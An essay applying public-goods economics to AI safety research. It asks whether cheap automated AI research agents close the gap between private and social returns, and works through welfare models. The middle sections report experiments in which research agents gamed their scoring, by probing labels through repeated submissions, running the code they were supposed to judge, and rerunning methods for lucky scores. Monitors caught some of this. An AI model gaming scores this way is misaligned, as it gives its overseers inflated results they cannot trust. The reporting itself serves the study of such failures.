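# Does Cheap Automated Research Labor Close the Gap Between Private and Social Returns to AI Safety Work?

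## Why safety research is undersupplied: private and social returns

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, while capability research makes them more able. Two branches of safety research are interpretability and evaluation. Interpretability researchers examine the billions of numbers that determine a trained model's behavior and try to explain why it gave a particular answer. Evaluators write tests meant to show, before a company releases a model, whether it has a dangerous skill, such as helping a user carry out a cyberattack. Both branches are immature. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts from more than 30 countries advised on, states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that current tests do not reliably catch dangerous capabilities before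 deployment.

AI developers pay for some safety research by employing safety teams. Philanthropic foundations make grants to universities and non-profit groups, and governments fund public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most people who benefit from the research pay nothing. For example, if an evaluator finds a way to detect when a model scores below its real abilities on a test, every other developer can use the method, and everyone whom such a model might have harmed is a little safer.

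Economists expect a market to supply too little of anything whose social returns exceed its private returns. AI research agents, which propose, run and write up research with little human help, now do some safety research for a few dollars an hour. Whether they can end the shortage of safety research depends on what causes it.

### Public goods and the Samuelson condition

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is not excludable, meaning that nobody can easily refuse it to people who do not pay or qualify. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by these two properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is a private good, since burning a barrel uses it up and the owner can keep others away. Fish in the open ocean also run out, but nobody can keep others from catching them. A satellite network can serve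 one more subscriber without loss to the rest, but its operator can cut off anyone who stops paying. A stable climate is a public good because one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut others out of it.

What kind of good a safety result is depends partly on what its owner does with it. A published method for testing models is a public good. If a developer keeps the method in-house, it is a club good, like a satellite network, because one person's use doesn't leave less for others but the developer can still exclude them. The developer cannot withhold the protection the method gives in the same way, because when a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, the developer cannot choose which members of the public are safer.

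The private return to a piece of research is the benefit that goes to whoever pays for it. The social return is the benefit to everyone, the payer included, and the wedge is the gap between the two, which one can state as a difference or as a ratio. The economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should want. Efficient supply, in what economists now call the Samuelson condition, requires that the marginal benefits of all users add up to the marginal cost:

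MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what the first party gains from one more unit of the good, MBₙ is what the last of the n parties gains, and MC is what the unit costs. The benefits add because all the parties use the same unit, whereas a loaf of bread feeds only the person who eats it. A party that decides alone considers only its own benefit, so it stops paying once that benefit falls below the cost, even though the sum of all the benefits may still be far above it.

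In a hypothetical example, ten parties would each gain 1 from a research result that costs 5 to produce. The total gain is 10, so producing it would leave the world better off by 5. But each party would spend 5 to gain only 1, so none of them does the research. The wedge between social and private returns is 9, or ten to one as a ratio.

In principle, the ten parties could solve the problem by splitting the cost, with each paying 0.5 and coming out 0.5 ahead. But if one drops out and the other nine still go ahead, they pay about 0.56 each and the one that dropped out gets the full benefit of 1 without paying. All ten can see this, so each has a reason to drop out. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same free riding in AI safety, among countries and research institutions as well as companies.

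The shortfall is not inevitable, though. If one of the ten gained 6 instead of 1, it would pay the whole 5 out of self-interest, and the rest would benefit too. Economists, following Mancur Olson, call a group with such a member privileged, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be in that position for some parts of AI safety.

### How large the wedge is for research in general

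Research of every kind benefits people who did not pay for it, and economists have tried for decades to measure how much. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated the share of the gains from new technology that innovators keep. For American nonfarm business over the postwar period, he put it at about 2.2 percent, according to the summary in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He estimated that an innovator captures 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and that this profit then erodes by 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors copy the idea or replace it with something better, while society continues to benefit.

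Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return to investment and risk-taking, so a firm that recovers its research budget plus an ordinary profit is treated as having kept nothing. His estimate therefore does not mean that social returns are 45 times private returns. It is also an average, and the share of gains that innovators capture varies widely. Drug companies, with well-defined products and strong patents, may capture a large part of the gains they create. In weather forecasting, the knowledge is in the public domain and nearly all of the benefit passes to users. Published safety research looks much more like weather forecasting than drug development.

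Other research compares private and social returns directly. A firm's research and development (R&D) helps firms that use similar technology, which learn from it, and hurts firms that sell similar products, which lose customers. If the damage to rivals outweighed the learning, firms could be doing too much R&D. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for American firms. They measured how similar two firms' technology was by the overlap between their patents, and how similar their product markets were by the overlap between their sales. The learning effect was larger, and they estimated that the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return.

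Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data running to 2015. They estimated a marginal social return of 57.7 percent and a marginal private return of 13.6 percent, and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four since the 1980s. A sensible firm stops spending when the next project would no longer pay for itself, even though, on these estimates, that project would still return more than 50 percent to society.

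Firms in a booming field may all increase their R&D and gain market value at the same time, which can look like spillovers even if there are none. When Lucking and colleagues used changes in R&D tax credits to get around this problem, the estimated effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value fell by two-thirds, though the effect on productivity held up. I therefore trust the direction of their result more than the exact ratio.

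Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing spillovers from firm to firm. They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, and it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The ratio of benefit to cost is then

ρ = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in productivity that research produces, r is the discount rate that converts future gains into today's money, and x / y is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States they take g as 1.8 percent and x / y as 2.7 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent the formula gives about 13, in line with their statement that a dollar of R&D creates over $10 of benefits. Put as a rate of return, this is 67 percent.

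That calculation credits formal R&D with all productivity growth, an assumption Jones and Summers relax in the same chapter. Allowing for slow adoption of new ideas, or for growth that comes from learning on the job, lowers the estimated return, while counting health gains that national income misses raises it. They conclude that the return remains very high under plausible assumptions. However, this is the average return on all research, and the Samuelson condition concerns the next project, which may be worth less than the average one. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), an evidence review, gives a range of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 spent.

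### Why the wedge may be larger for safety

A firm that invents a better battery loses part of the gain to imitators, but its customers still pay it for batteries. The people who benefit from safety research are often not customers. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is an AI system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

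Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Bengio and colleagues doubt that they reliably will, because outsiders can seldom tie a harm to a specific design choice and because developers share responsibility with users and the companies that build on their models. For the worst outcomes, there would be no legal remedy. One anonymous panelist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pointed out that nobody would hold a developer liable for human extinction, and described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

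Competition can make the private return to safety research negative, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival. The battery case has no close parallel, since a firm that does more battery research normally gains on its competitors.

The argument so far rests on incentives. Bengio and colleagues say that market dynamics "may" create the mismatch but give no figure, so the claim that the gap between private and social returns is larger for safety research than for other research lacks the kind of measurement that Lucking and colleagues made for R&D in general. The closest estimate is of how much spending would be worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) ran 10 million simulations, with the chance that AI kills everyone set between 0 and 2 percent.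 The best level of spending averaged about 8 percent of national income and was zero in a third of the runs. He argues that the United States should spend at least 1 percent, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. Jones had to assume both the odds of disaster and how far money would reduce them, and his total covers every way of reducing the risk, of which research is only one.

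Some safety work, however, is simply part of a good product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer one. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit, since each firm gains partly at its rivals' expense. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety measures make a model more capable, and a developer can sell that added capability.

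Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not cover the cases that worry Jones. Even for everyday errors, the gap between private and social returns reappears with the company that provides the underlying model. That company may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every agency at once and the company's fees do not capture the full gain. The private return to safety work is therefore much higher when a paying customer would notice the failure than when the damage would fall on strangers.

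### What cheaper labor could change

AI research agents lower the cost of a result without changing who benefits from it. This could close the gap. In the ten-party example, if the cost falls from 5 to below 1, any one party has reason to pay for the result alone.

It is also possible that the gap remains. Cheaper research makes more projects worth doing for a single payer, but also for society. If the social return is ten times the private return, a lower price does not by itself change that ratio.

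Or the limit on safety research could shift from labor to other inputs. Research also requires compute (the chips and machine time for running experiments), often access to a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), and verification that the result is correct and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Owners can withhold the chips and models, and people who can check the work are scarce. If these inputs stay expensive while labor becomes nearly free, they will limit how much safety research gets done, and the savings on labor may go to whoever controls them.

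## What automated safety research costs and what it delivers

The claim that AI agents can do safety research for a few dollars an hour rests on two experiments by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and in its fellowship program. Both experiments concerned alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, and both gave the agents a score to improve. Similar agents did far worse when researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere gave them open questions with no score.

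### One problem with one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. This is a small-scale version of a problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as if the labels had been correct. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

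PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With invented figures of 60 percent for the teacher, 65 percent for the student and 80 percent for the ceiling, the PGR is 0.25.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so that a training run took less than two hours. On the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. The agents had isolated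 workspaces but shared findings and code on a forum, and a server scored their predictions with no limit on submissions. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Model use and training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that they still achieved almost three times the human result.

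To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to math and coding tasks, allowing only their settings to change. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on math but only 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result there. The other scored 0.75 on math and made the student worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the 0.97 method seems not to have had a production trial. The failure is weak evidence that such methods cannot transfer, because they tried only one idea and suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, but the $18,000 bought no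 measurable improvement in a product.

The agents also found ways to score points without solving the problem. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit as often as they wanted, so the test data in effect became data to tune against, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on math and coding are a better guide to the method's value.

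Anthropic also says that the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the second experiment, which covered ten known ways models misbehave. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request so the model complies) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a document the model processes). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

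An agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing its proposed method, and submitted the code to a monitoring model, which checked for rule-breaking such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On each benchmark, the agents' result was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

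share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and a perfect score is 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalizes neglecting any one benchmark. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 30 percent.

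The best methods closed 82 percent of the gap for deception and 79 percent for prompt injection, but only 40 percent for hallucination and 26 percent for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. It did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the replies. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

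Having several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two others, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12 percent.

Some of the added safety may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In another run, on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48, refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored about 22.

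Cheating appeared to be rarer than in April, though the monitors may have missed some. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the winning methods.

The last part of the experiment came closest to real product development. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of it. The agent could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

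This result is much better than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, but the comparison favors the agent because it spent the 60 hours optimizing for this audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, because they measured only ten failures. They did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### What the prices leave out

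In the August experiment, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. The $4 figure and April's $22 cover different things, so they don't show that the price fell by four-fifths in four months.

| Price | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $22 per agent-hour (Wen and colleagues) | Model use and training runs | Choosing the problem, building the datasets and removing shortcuts from them, inspecting the methods |
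| $4 per agent-hour (Chen and colleagues) | Model use by the agent | GPU time for training and scoring, choosing and checking benchmarks, reviewing the results |
| $150 per researcher-hour (Chen and colleagues) | Pay for developing a written proposal | GPU time, and the work of implementing and testing the proposal |

The importance of the missing GPU time depends on the size of the models. For one failure in the main experiment, five agents working the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each would add about $190, assuming for illustration that a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour.

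Chen and colleagues also ran a larger version of the experiment, with twelve agents working for seven days on all ten failures at once, in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight GPUs. One run uses about 16,100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at the assumed price, while the agents would cost about $8,000. Including the GPUs would raise the cost per agent-hour from $4 to $24.

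The $4 price also leaves out human work, since it covers only the agents' search for methods. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand, and they did this for several benchmarks per failure. They describe a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

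The comparison with human researchers is also uneven. The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, while one idea that took a researcher eight hours cost $1,200.

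But the human researchers only wrote proposals, which Chen and colleagues implemented without letting the researchers see the results or fix what went wrong. The agents could test a method, look at the score and try again, and their final score is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which suggests that the untested proposals often needed only the debugging that any researcher would do. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

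Human ideas did not help the agents. In 30 runs, agents started from a researcher's proposal, which they could then improve, and did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point. At least for problems of this kind, an experienced researcher's opening idea seems to add little.

The April comparison was fairer in one respect, because the two authors could run experiments and adjust. But they only tuned existing methods and spent far fewer hours than the agents. If they each worked eight hours a day for seven days, their time was worth $16,800 at the August rate of $150 an hour, which is about what the agents cost. For that amount, the agents did 800 hours of work, which would have cost $120,000 at the human rate, and scored much higher.

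### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the data in a table have drifted from the data a model learned from.

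For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, separate credit for GPUs, and open access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents were good engineers. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments on their own, although most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

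The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their results. They abandoned promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

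Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced the design. Their precautions against this included giving the agents an extra day and repeating one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. The grades are so low that a modest bias among the reviewers would not change the conclusion. The grades do not show what later models can do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 next.

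The agents in the August experiment also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The software around the model differed, but the largest difference was probably in the tasks. An agent with a reliable score can make 150 attempts and keep the best, so poor judgment about which idea to pursue does little harm. Without a score, the agent has to decide for itself whether an idea failed or was just tested badly.

Failed attempts raise the cost of a usable result. The agents that wrote the two papers each used between a third and two-fifths of their credit, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200. If one attempt in ten produced a good paper (a hypothetical rate), model use would cost ten times as much per good paper, and somebody would still have to read all ten to find it. None of the three runs succeeded, so the real rate is unknown.

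### Is a completed task getting cheaper?

AI companies charge for model use by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, because newer reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering. If the price per token halves and the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 percent more.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to run entire benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science knowledge and competition math fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Software engineering showed a similar trend, but with much less data. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models grew and did more reasoning. About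 half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a slower decline. It used 21,024 posted prices to compare models of equal capability, and estimated that the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (uncertainty range about 10 to 60 percent). Nearly all of this decline came from better models being released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Its price index did not fall between January and July 2026. The data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

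Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. This conflicts less with Zhu's own result than it appears to, because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to complete a task, whereas Zhu measures prices across the whole market. Zhu's per-task figures also apply a single measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, to every earlier month. Those figures include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so he concludes that he cannot test their estimate.

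Whether automated research gets cheaper over time depends on which model it requires. Once agents can do a task, the cost of having it done to the same standard probably falls quickly, so the weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026 should be much cheaper to repeat in 2027. A team that always needs the newest model doesn't get these savings and may pay more each year. Both trends apply only to the cost of using models, not to the GPU time and human work that the $4 figure leaves out.

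### Which research has become cheap

Safety research has become cheap when someone has already defined a score for the problem and each attempt takes minutes or hours. Reducing a known failure such as sycophancy in a small model meets both conditions. Based on the figures above, agents can test about 150 methods for roughly $1,150, which is less than one researcher's working day costs, though this excludes the monitoring models and all human work.

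The price has not fallen in the same way where either condition is missing. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anybody to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, so each attempt takes many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

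Anthropic likewise says that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research, and suggests that evaluating results could replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck. Some safety work consists entirely of these fuzzier problems. For example, an evaluator who wants to detect when a model hides its abilities cannot give the agents a score to improve, because the task is to create a score that can be trusted.

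## How a lower cost changes the efficient amount and the amount produced

When research gets cheaper, the efficient amount of it rises, and funders buy more. The shortage ends only if the amount they buy catches up with the efficient amount. Whether it does depends on how quickly the value of additional research falls as more is done.

The unit cost c is the full cost of one more usable research result, including labor, compute, access and verification. These components may not all get cheaper together, but the analysis starts with the case where they do.

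### Two amounts at every cost

Suppose n parties benefit equally from safety research. Each values a total amount of research G at b·v(G), where b measures how much each party has at stake and v describes how value grows with the amount of research. The slope v′(G) is the value of one more unit when G units already exist. It normally falls as G rises, because researchers tend to do the most useful work first.

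In these terms, the Samuelson condition for the efficient amount Gₑ is

n·b·v′(Gₑ) = c

A party that decides alone counts only its own benefit, so private provision produces an amount Gₚ that satisfies

b·v′(Gₚ) = c

This condition does not depend on the number of parties. Ten parties with equal stakes that decide separately end up with only as much research as one of them would have bought alone, because each takes account of what the others have already paid for. How they react to one another affects who pays, but not the total.

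Dividing one condition by the other gives

v′(Gₚ) / v′(Gₑ) = n

The ratio is n at every cost low enough for private parties to buy anything. *Public Goods*, a set of university lecture notes, works out the case of two contributors, where the marginal values add up to 2 although efficiency requires a sum of 1.

With ten parties and a unit cost of 5, the last unit that anyone buys is worth 50 to society. If the cost falls to 0.05, the last unit is worth 0.5. Its social value is still ten times its cost, but the difference between the two has shrunk from 45 to 0.45. However, the amount produced may now fall short of the efficient amount by many more units.

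The damage from the shortage depends on both the number of missing units and what each would have added. The welfare loss is the net benefit that society gives up when research stops at Gₚ instead of Gₑ. It is the sum, over all the missing units, of their value to everyone minus their cost:

loss = ∫ (n·b·v′(G) − c) dG, from Gₚ to Gₑ

Adding up benefits like this assumes that the amount a party would pay for research does not depend on its wealth. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, says such assumptions are not very realistic because they imply that rich communities want the same public goods as poor ones. The assumption keeps the algebra simple, and the main result for the first shape of demand below holds without it.

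### When each doubling of research is worth the same

Suppose that v′(G) = 1/G, so that the hundredth unit is worth a hundredth as much as the first. Every doubling of the total then adds the same value, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Solving the two conditions gives

Gₑ = n·b/c and Gₚ = b/c

Private provision is 1/n of the efficient amount at every cost. With ten parties and b = 1, the parties buy 1 unit at a unit cost of 1, when 10 would be efficient. If the cost falls to 0.01, they buy 100 units, when 1,000 would be efficient. Their total spending stays the same because they buy a hundred times as many units at a hundredth of the price.

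The welfare loss is b·(n·ln n − n + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 14 in the example. The formula does not contain c, so the loss is the same at both costs. The price cut makes the number of missing units a hundred times larger, but each one would have added a hundredth as much net value.

In a related example from Bergstrom, wealth does matter. Everyone divides their resources between private goods and one public good, and the efficient share for the public good is the same whatever it costs to produce. If ten equally rich people give private goods and the public good equal weight, the efficient share is half of all resources. Solving for private provision in the same setup gives a share of one-eleventh, which also does not depend on cost.

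There is some reason to expect research to have this shape. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in fields made up of many separate problems, total benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling is worth about as much as the last. (G then counts units of effort instead of finished results, which leaves the algebra unchanged.) The argument assumes that the difficulty of the problems varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value. There are then about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000, and solving the second group takes ten times as much work for about the same benefit.

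Cotton-Barratt points to drug development, where the rate of US approvals has held roughly steady while resources grew exponentially. This fits the rule but doesn't prove that easy problems running out is the cause, and he acknowledges there could be other causes. He also expects the rule to break down at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

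### When value falls faster or more slowly

A more general form is v′(G) = G^(−η), where the number η (eta) sets how quickly additional research loses value. The previous case is η = 1. Solving the two conditions again gives

Gₑ = (n·b/c)^(1/η) and Gₚ = (b/c)^(1/η)

Private provision is now a fraction n^(−1/η) of the efficient amount, and again this fraction does not change with cost, but the loss does. As c falls, the number of missing units grows in proportion to c^(−1/η) and the net value of each one shrinks in proportion to c, so the loss is proportional to c^((η−1)/η). As c falls, the loss therefore shrinks toward zero if η is above 1 and grows if η is below 1.

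If η = 2 and AI failures do 1/G of damage to each party, doubling the amount of research halves the damage. With ten parties, b = 1 and a unit cost of 1, the parties buy 1 unit where about 3.2 would be efficient, and the loss is about 4.7. At a unit cost of 0.01, they buy 10 units where about 32 would be efficient, and the loss is about 0.47. The parties still buy less than a third of the efficient amount, but the loss is small because little damage is left to prevent.

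For η = 1/2, value grows with the square root of the amount of research. Bergstrom gives an example of this kind with two people, in which the efficient amount is 1 and a person who decides alone buys a quarter. With ten parties, private provision is 1 percent of the efficient amount. If b = 1 and the unit cost falls from 1 to 0.01, the net benefit of what the parties buy rises from 19 to 1,900, and the loss from buying too little rises from 81 to 8,100, so both grow 100-fold.

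This second case may be relevant to a young field such as AI safety. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in young ones. If results follow the same pattern, safety research would currently have an η of about 1/2, and cheaper research would increase the loss. A count of leading researchers is an indirect measure of progress, and Cotton-Barratt is unsure how good it is.

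Safety budgets may also show whether the loss is growing, because in this model a change in cost changes total spending and the loss by the same proportion. If budgets rise as research gets cheaper, η is below 1 and the loss is growing. If they fall, η is above 1 and the loss is shrinking. This test is hard to apply in practice because budgets also rise when people become more worried about AI, and one would have to separate that effect from the effect of the lower price.

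### When the benefits run out

The previous shapes allow for unlimited research, since another unit always has some value. But a field can also reach satiation, the point at which more research adds nothing. Suppose that v′(G) = 1 − G/100. The first unit is worth 1 to each party, the fiftieth is worth half as much, and after 100 units there is nothing left to gain. With b = 1 and ten parties, the conditions become

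Gₑ = 100·(1 − c/10) and Gₚ = 100·(1 − c)

Private provision is zero if c is 1 or more.

| Unit cost | Private provision | Efficient amount | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 125 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 405 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 95 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 99.9 | 0.04 |

Once the parties start buying research, the gap closes quickly as the unit cost falls. The loss is 405·c² for any unit cost c up to 1, so a tenfold fall in cost makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

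Before that point, the shortage gets worse. When the cost falls from 5 to 1, private provision stays at zero but much more research becomes worth doing, so the loss more than triples. Someone who saw only this stage might conclude that cheaper research does not help.

The risk function in Charles Jones's model of spending on existential risk also has benefits that run out. Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

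Here δ₀ is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. Each additional dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk, so if the first trillion dollars removes half of it, the next trillion removes half of what is left. For a curve like this, as cost falls, the efficient and private amounts both grow, the gap between them stays at a fixed number of units, and the loss falls in proportion to cost.

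In Jones's results, the efficient budget rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective, as one would expect when benefits run out. He measures effectiveness by the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's national income would eliminate. When that share is 20 percent, the best level of spending is 7.2 percent of national income a year. The best level rises to 15.8 percent when the share is 50 percent, then falls to 12.5 percent when the share is 80 percent, because less risk is left to remove. The share of removable risk that this spending eliminates rises throughout, from 15 to 67 to 87 percent.

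His approximations also show that spending can fall to zero when the spender considers only part of the benefits. In the baseline case, the first dollar spent on reducing risk is worth about three dollars to society, so somebody who received less than a third of that benefit would spend nothing. If spending became ten times as effective, the threshold would drop to about a thirtieth.

Closing the gap does not make AI safe, though. In Jones's baseline, money can remove only half of a 1 percent risk of extinction, so the other half could remain even if private spending matched the efficient amount. Jones also does not think the world is near the point where the benefits of spending run out. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is far above the current level.

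### Projects that nobody can do by halves

The algebra so far assumes that parties can buy research in small units. But half of an evaluation suite may be useless, and an investigation into how a model represents its goals may show nothing until it is nearly complete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has large upfront fixed costs and much of the benefit spills over to others.

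Suppose that a project costs C and is worth b to each of n parties. One party will pay for it alone if b is at least C. Society should want it if n·b is at least C. Nobody does the projects in between, for which

b < C ≤ n·b

With ten parties and b = 1, the worthwhile projects that nobody does are those that cost more than 1 and no more than 10. If all costs fall tenfold, a project that used to cost 8 now costs 0.8, so one party has reason to pay for it. But a project that used to cost 40, which was not worth doing for society as a whole, now costs 4. It is worth 10 to the ten parties together but only 1 to each, so it becomes a worthwhile project that nobody does.

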